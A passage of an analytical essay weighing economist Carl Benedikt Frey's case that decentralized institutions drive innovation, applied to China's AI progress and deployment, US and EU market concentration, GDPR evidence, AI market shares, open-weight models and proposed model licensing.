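The record so far favours the first. She Zongming says Kimi K3 cut the gap from more than a year to about four months in 2026, while party control was tight and chips were scarce. Frey's narrower 2020 prediction, that China was unlikely to overtake the United States, has held up. The decline he predicts for the wider economy isn't visible in AI.

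He is also less certain than he used to be. When he told Chicago Booth that AI may need new ideas, he added that it was "far from clear" which system was best placed to deliver them. If a Chinese company introduced an important method and kept the lead for a year or two, that would be strong evidence against his theory. Chinese companies staying close behind would not be, because he argues that centralized countries can do that.

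### The safety net and deployment

In an August 2026 column in The Korea Times, Frey disputed the expectation that China would do better at deployment, the spread of a technology into ordinary firms, offices and public services. The reasoning behind that expectation is that a government that can ignore protests should find it easier to automate jobs.

Frey's evidence is that China has started to hold AI back. In April, a Chinese court ruled that an AI company couldn't dismiss an employee merely because it had automated his job. Soon afterwards, regulators reportedly stopped issuing licences for driverless vehicles nationwide. Many robotaxis had failed at once in Wuhan, where taxi drivers had long asked the authorities to slow the technology down. State media have also criticized companies for considering layoffs because of AI.

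Frey attributes this to China's weak safety net. Public social spending is only around 10% of GDP, less than half the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and few unemployed people receive benefits. Losing a job to AI can therefore be a disaster, and the government has reason to fear the anger that would follow. South Korea and Taiwan suppressed independent unions when they industrialized, but they could also promise workers factory jobs and rising wages. In China, AI threatens educated young office workers at a time when growth is slowing and many of them can't afford a home.

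Frey contrasts this with England during the Industrial Revolution. From 1601, the Old Poor Law obliged parishes to support people who were out of work. He cites the economists Avner Greif and Murat Iyigun, who found that counties with higher poor relief per head had fewer riots as industry grew. This supports the idea that relief reduced unrest, but it's weaker evidence that relief sped up mechanization. A county could have few riots and few new machines, and counties that paid more may have differed in other ways.

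The Chinese evidence is thin as well. It includes one court case and a licensing freeze that followed a technical failure and might have happened in any country. Beijing is also pushing hard for wider use of AI. Its AI Plus plan, which Gregory and Hammond describe, calls for AI to be deeply integrated into six key areas, with a target of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials may game these targets as they gamed the patent counts, but the plan doesn't suggest that the government has become timid about AI.

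An episode in Frey's own book complicates this argument. After 1993, China cut about 33 million jobs in state-owned companies, or 43% of the total, and the premier told the workers to look for jobs in the private sector. Gilder reports that most of them found one. Urban private employment rose from 11 million in 1992 to 79 million in 2007. So China has managed enormous job losses before without much of a welfare state. Frey could reply that the economy was booming then and might not absorb so many workers now, but his argument would then depend on slow growth as much as on low social spending.

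The column is hard to reconcile with Frey's claim that centralized states are good at scaling. If China can't invent AI because it is centralized and can't spread it because it fears unrest, it has no advantage left under his framework. The two claims fit together better if producing a known technology at scale is a different task from getting firms to adopt a new one. China built the world's largest high-speed rail network by taking foreign trains and producing them at record speed. Engineers knew what to build, and new railways don't put millions of office workers out of a job. Putting AI into offices means changing people's daily work, and nobody can specify in advance how each firm should do that.

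Frey made a similar point about electricity in 2020. The engineer Charles Steinmetz predicted in 1923 that the electric grid would lead to socialism, because only a socialist system could manage it. Public money helped bring power to rural America. But the big gain in manufacturing came when engineers experimented on the factory floor, gave each machine its own motor, and rearranged the machines to follow the flow of work. A central government can build data centres much as it builds railways, but companies still have to work out for themselves how to use AI.

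## Concentrated power in the West and what Frey's argument implies for AI policy

Frey's criticism of the United States resembles his criticism of China, except that he blames large companies for much of the problem. American productivity grew quickly between about 1995 and 2004, but its growth has been disappointing since. He told Chicago Booth that this is partly because a few firms now dominate most industries, so fewer newcomers challenge them, even in technology.

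### How American incumbents protect themselves

Incumbents have several ways to keep challengers out. In a "killer acquisition", a firm buys a promising rival just to shut it down. Non-compete clauses stop employees from leaving for a competitor or founding one. California doesn't enforce them, and Frey cites this as one reason Silicon Valley pulled ahead of Route 128, the technology cluster around Boston.

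Patents can also keep newcomers out. A digital product may involve a thousand of them, and often nobody knows what a patent covers until a court decides. Large firms can bargain with their patent portfolios, but a start-up has nothing to trade. Frey cites the economist James Bessen's estimate that, outside drugs and chemicals, patent litigation costs firms more than their patents earn them.

Frey argues that politics has done more than efficiency to concentrate markets, relying on work by the economists Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon. Efficiency could also favor large firms, since software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy. One of the pair's tests, which Philippon explains in the NBER's *The Economics and Politics of Market Concentration*, uses Tobin's q, the market value of an industry's firms divided by the book value of their assets. If firms that cost $10 billion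 to set up are worth $20 billion on the stock market, q is 2, and new firms should enter the industry. New firms did enter high-q industries from the 1960s to the late 1990s, but this link broke down in the 2000s. Frey says that Gutiérrez and Philippon mainly blame lobbying, which has won incumbents patent extensions and licensing rules that are hard for newcomers to meet.

The test is good evidence that high profits no longer attract new firms as they used to, but weaker evidence about why. Book values leave out much of what a modern company owns, such as know-how and software it wrote itself, so q can be high even when entry would be very expensive. Large firms also have more to protect and more money to spend on lobbying, so concentration may cause lobbying as well as result from it.

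Frey wrote most of the book before Donald Trump's re-election and thinks things have since become much worse. Tariffs weaken the foreign competition that used to keep concentrated industries in check, and well-connected firms can get exemptions more easily. Frey told Science|Business, a news site about research policy, that American companies now need managers who are good at politics rather than technology. The US government has also bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel, which gives it a reason to favour the company over its competitors.

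Cuts to the civil service leave the president with more power but fewer people who can carry out his policies. Frey says this makes the United States look more like Russia than China, whose civil service is still capable. For example, a government that wanted to abolish the tax authority could introduce a flat tax first, but if it cuts staff while keeping the complicated tax code, it collects less tax. Antitrust cases also need skilled officials, so a weaker civil service probably helps incumbents.

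These changes are too recent to explain a slowdown that began around 2004, so they matter more for Frey's forecast than for his explanation of the past.

### Europe's "worst of both worlds"

Frey thinks Europe makes it hard for companies to grow and for countries to experiment. A carmaker can sell the same car across the European Union, but the market for services is much less unified, so digital firms struggle to expand abroad. Common EU rules also leave member states little room to try different institutions. Before Germany unified in 1871, by contrast, its states competed to give universities money and freedom, which later helped the country lead in chemicals.

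Frey therefore wants a more integrated market for services, but he is wary of centralizing research funding, because a few assessors would then decide which ideas get money. These positions are compatible if the EU removes barriers to selling across borders and leaves universities, research and labour law mostly to its members. Frey doesn't specify which powers he would give to the EU and which he would leave to its members.

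He also says that European regulation burdens new firms, which he has researched himself. The EU has enforced a privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), since May 2018. Frey told Chicago Booth that it had harmed small firms in particular, and that larger ones offset the cost by capturing more of the market. He thinks AI regulation could have the same effect.

Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, studied how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected about 277,000 patent-holding companies outside the EU. The law also covers foreign companies that target people in the EU. They calculated the share of each industry's consumer sales that went to the EU in 2010, and checked whether profits fell more after 2018 where that share was larger. They estimated that profits fell 2.1% among highly exposed technology firms. Sales didn't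 fall, which suggests that the law raised costs rather than driving customers away. The effect faded after a year, and there was no significant average effect across all the firms in the sample.

The evidence on small firms is weaker. They did worse than large ones when the economists measured size by employees or assets, but not when they measured it by sales. The database contains relatively few small firms, so the economists advise caution. An earlier version by Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), also called *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, estimated much larger effects, with profits falling by 8% on average and by nearly twice as much among small technology companies.

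The published study doesn't support Frey's claim about market share. A VoxEU article on the earlier results said large technology companies had "seemingly taken market share" from smaller ones, but the published version finds no effect on sales for firms of any size.

Other research gives Frey more support. Koski and Valmari, in *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance*, compared European companies with American ones and found that small and medium-sized European firms that rely on data fared worst. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reviews the wider literature and finds that most studies report harm to firms, along with some real gains in privacy. The GDPR probably hurt small firms more than large ones, but Frey's own estimates are too small and uncertain to be much use in predicting the effects of AI regulation.

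Frey does think Europe has one advantage, because lobbyists have less hold over officials in Brussels. His GDPR paper gives some reason to doubt this, since it reports that Facebook doubled its EU lobbying budget in 2017 and that Google, Facebook and Apple were among the five biggest corporate lobbyists there.

### How concentrated the AI market is

Frey wrote in 2025 that Microsoft and OpenAI together controlled about 70% of the commercial market for language models. He put Nvidia's share of the specialized chips that train them at about 92%.

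More recent figures measure somewhat different things. The investment firm a16z, which owns part of OpenAI, surveyed executives at 100 large companies about their spending on models. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a survey of the platforms companies use to build AI agents. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, covers coding tools. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* covers only start-ups, so it leaves out Google and Microsoft.

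| Market | Share of the leading companies |
|---|---|
| Large companies' spending on AI models | OpenAI about 56% |
| Companies' main platform for AI agents, August 2026 | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% |
| Business spending on AI coding tools, 2026 | Top two companies 70% |
| Revenue of AI start-ups, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI 89% |

These markets are concentrated, but OpenAI no longer dominates all of them. The executives in a16z's survey expected OpenAI's share of their spending to fall to 53% in 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18% each, according to The Decoder.

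The success of OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, complicates Frey's argument. He told Science|Business that challenging incumbents isn't impossible, "but it's getting harder". He treats OpenAI as an exception, but Anthropic is now a second one. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but Google may have held back for fear of hurting its search business. That fits Frey's account of why incumbents hesitate, but it also means that Google's dominance didn't keep newcomers out.

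But both start-ups needed money and computing power from large firms. Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Amazon owns an estimated mid-to-high-teens percentage of Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over ten years. Amazon resells Claude to its own customers but also builds competing models. A start-up without such a partner would find it very hard to train a leading model.

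Anthropic does have some choice of chip supplier. The investment site InterCapital counts about $145 billion of disclosed computing commitments by the company, covering chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. The Nvidia portion comes from SpaceX, which charges $1.25 billion a month, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. So a major AI company can now get most of its disclosed computing without Nvidia, although these figures don't show Nvidia's share of the whole market.

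High market shares also don't guarantee power over prices. The Harvard economist Jason Furman points out in an interview with Sweet (2026), *Who'll win AI race?*, that switching between Claude and ChatGPT is fairly easy. Facebook users, by contrast, had to be where their friends were. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, adds that open-weight models, even if they win few customers, limit what closed companies can charge. The market is also growing so fast that today's shares may not last. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* puts business spending on AI deployment at $177 billion, more than four times the previous year's market. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in good news about the industry.

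Concentration in the industries that use AI may matter more in the long run than concentration among AI companies. Frey (2025) said on an IMF podcast that as these industries become more concentrated, they will use AI more for automation and less for new products. A dominant bank, for instance, can safely use AI to cut its costs, while a new kind of banking might undermine its existing business. If Frey is right, competition between AI companies won't be enough to create new industries.

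### Whether private interests have captured innovation

FEPS argues that Frey blames the wrong thing. In its view, private interests have captured innovation, and public caution is often reasonable when companies keep the profits and everyone else bears the harm. It adds that talented engineers work on advertising because it pays well, not because regulators stop them from doing something better.

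Frey accepts much of this. Incumbents capture innovation when they lobby for longer patents or buy rivals to close them, and FEPS acknowledges that he laments corporate concentration. The disagreement is about whether more competition would solve the problem. Five competing companies might still put their best engineers on advertising if it paid better than medical research. Frey's framework is mostly about how technology advances and spreads, so apart from his worry about automation, it offers little help in deciding what technology should be for.

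But FEPS's argument is also a reason to be careful with regulation. If companies are powerful enough to capture innovation, they may be able to capture new rules too. Frey told Chicago Booth that barriers to technological change could serve an incumbent, which would then keep those barriers in place for a long time.

### What Frey recommends

When Luigi Zingales asked what he would do as king for a day, Frey said he would politely decline. His advice on competition is fairly modest too. He thinks governments should protect "the competitive arena itself, rather than the fortunes of particular firms", and so shouldn't pick national champions. He wants them to enforce competition rules and act against anticompetitive behaviour, but he told McKinsey that he doesn't favour breaking up companies just because they have grown big.

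For AI, this would probably mean examining the stakes that cloud companies buy in start-ups and making it easier for engineers to change jobs. It would not mean splitting up OpenAI merely because it is large. But enforcement requires a government independent of the companies it regulates, and Zingales doubts that the United States has one. Frey admitted that there is no easy answer and that competition policy can itself become politicized.

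Frey's proposal for workers is more specific: Denmark's "flexicurity," which makes it easy for firms to dismiss people but gives those people generous unemployment benefits and retraining. Much of Europe instead protects particular jobs. In The Korea Times, Frey gives the example of the German software company SAP, which restructured around AI in 2024 and cut about 8,000 positions. It set aside €2.2 billion for buyouts and early retirement, or about €275,000 per position. A German works council also went to court to stop its employer from letting staff use ChatGPT, and although the council lost, the firm still had to fight the case.

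American firms can dismiss workers easily, but unemployment insurance reaches a shrinking share of unemployed people. Frey's argument about China's weak safety net therefore applies to the United States too, though he doesn't show that Danish firms adopt AI faster than others. Generous benefits also cost a lot, and someone would have to pay for them even if AI brings only modest growth.

### Deregulation and open-weight models

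American AI companies often say that regulation would help China win. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models said it would "let China take the lead on AI".

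Asked whether deregulating to beat China would lead to innovation, Frey said it could do the opposite. He thinks European rules do hold back innovation, but that fewer rules won't help much if American companies are all betting on the wrong technology. In his view, the American industry has made one big bet on closed language models. He mentioned Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who recently left Meta to set up a start-up in France, as a sign that new ideas may come from elsewhere.

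Chinese companies released open-weight models out of necessity, because they were behind. The models have gained users around the world, and Frey thinks they might make it hard for closed American models to turn a profit. "So far, that seems to have been a good bet," he said in March 2026. Open weights suit his framework because thousands of outsiders can adapt a model without asking its maker.

America's bet on closed models is less one-sided now. Patience reports that Meta released both a closed model and a large open-weight one in October 2026. Closed models still sell very well, so Frey's worry about profits hasn't come true yet. Paying for open models is the harder problem, because a company that gives its model away has to fund the next one from something else, such as advertising, cloud services or government support. This could make open-weight developers dependent on the large firms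 or officials that Frey distrusts.

### How the framework would judge licensing

The MONITOR Act, proposed by US senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced AI model. It isn't law as of December 2026, according to Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet*. Frey hasn't commented on the proposal.

His framework suggests two reasons to worry about such a rule. An approval process that costs $20 million is trivial for a company with $20 billion in revenue but could stop one with $50 million. Incumbents would also have years to influence the criteria and hire the officials who apply them. Frey says something similar already happens at the US patent office, where some examiners grant weak patents to technology companies and later work for them. A rule that covered only the most expensive models would spare most small firms, though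 it could still protect the leaders from their nearest challengers.

However, the framework leaves out the main reason for licensing, which is that a model might do catastrophic harm. Frey can tolerate many failed experiments because each one usually costs only its investors' money. But if twenty companies each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a catastrophically dangerous model, the chance that at least one does so is 64%, the same figure as in the example of twenty funders and a bad idea. In that case, having many independent developers increases the risk, and a single authority that can block a release becomes much more attractive.

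Frey told Chicago Booth that he wishes nobody had developed the cotton gin, which made slavery more profitable. But he thinks it is hard to know in advance which technologies will be harmful, so rules have to develop by trial and error, as technology does. He adds that there would hardly be a debate about AI regulation if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. The argument for trial and error is good when mistakes are small enough to learn from. Whether licensing is worth the loss of competition therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether officials could spot a dangerous model before its release, neither of which can be determined from Frey's history.

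### What winning the race could mean

Leading in AI wouldn't by itself save either country from stagnation. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had more scientists than the United States and spent more on research, yet it fell behind. Frey writes in The Korea Times that the AI race is also about "institutional capacity", and that the winner will be the country that makes workers secure enough to accept the technology.

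Furman doubts that the race has a finish line. He compares AI models to cars that keep getting faster. A racing driver cares about the difference between 100 and 500 miles an hour, but almost nobody else does. He thinks having the best model matters for cybersecurity, military uses, some advanced research and the companies' stock-market value, but that most people can manage with a much weaker one. He also expects each country to copy what the other works out.

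The exception for research may matter more than it seems, because Frey expects most long-run growth to come from new industries. If the discoveries behind those industries require the best models, a lead could be valuable even if few people use those models directly. But other countries could adopt the discoveries, as Japan did with American inventions.

Rivalry may also help by forcing governments to reform. Frey told Chicago Booth that Prussia abolished its guilds, the associations that controlled crafts, after Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806. Russia began to liberalize after it lost the Crimean War. Public movements can also force reform. In late nineteenth-century America, grassroots pressure led to a merit-based civil service and then to antitrust law.

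Competition with China could be good for the United States if it pushed Washington to take on its own incumbents. But some of those incumbents are now using the race to ask for government contracts and lighter regulation. Prussia and Russia reformed only after losing wars, and American leaders who think they are winning the race have less reason to reform.
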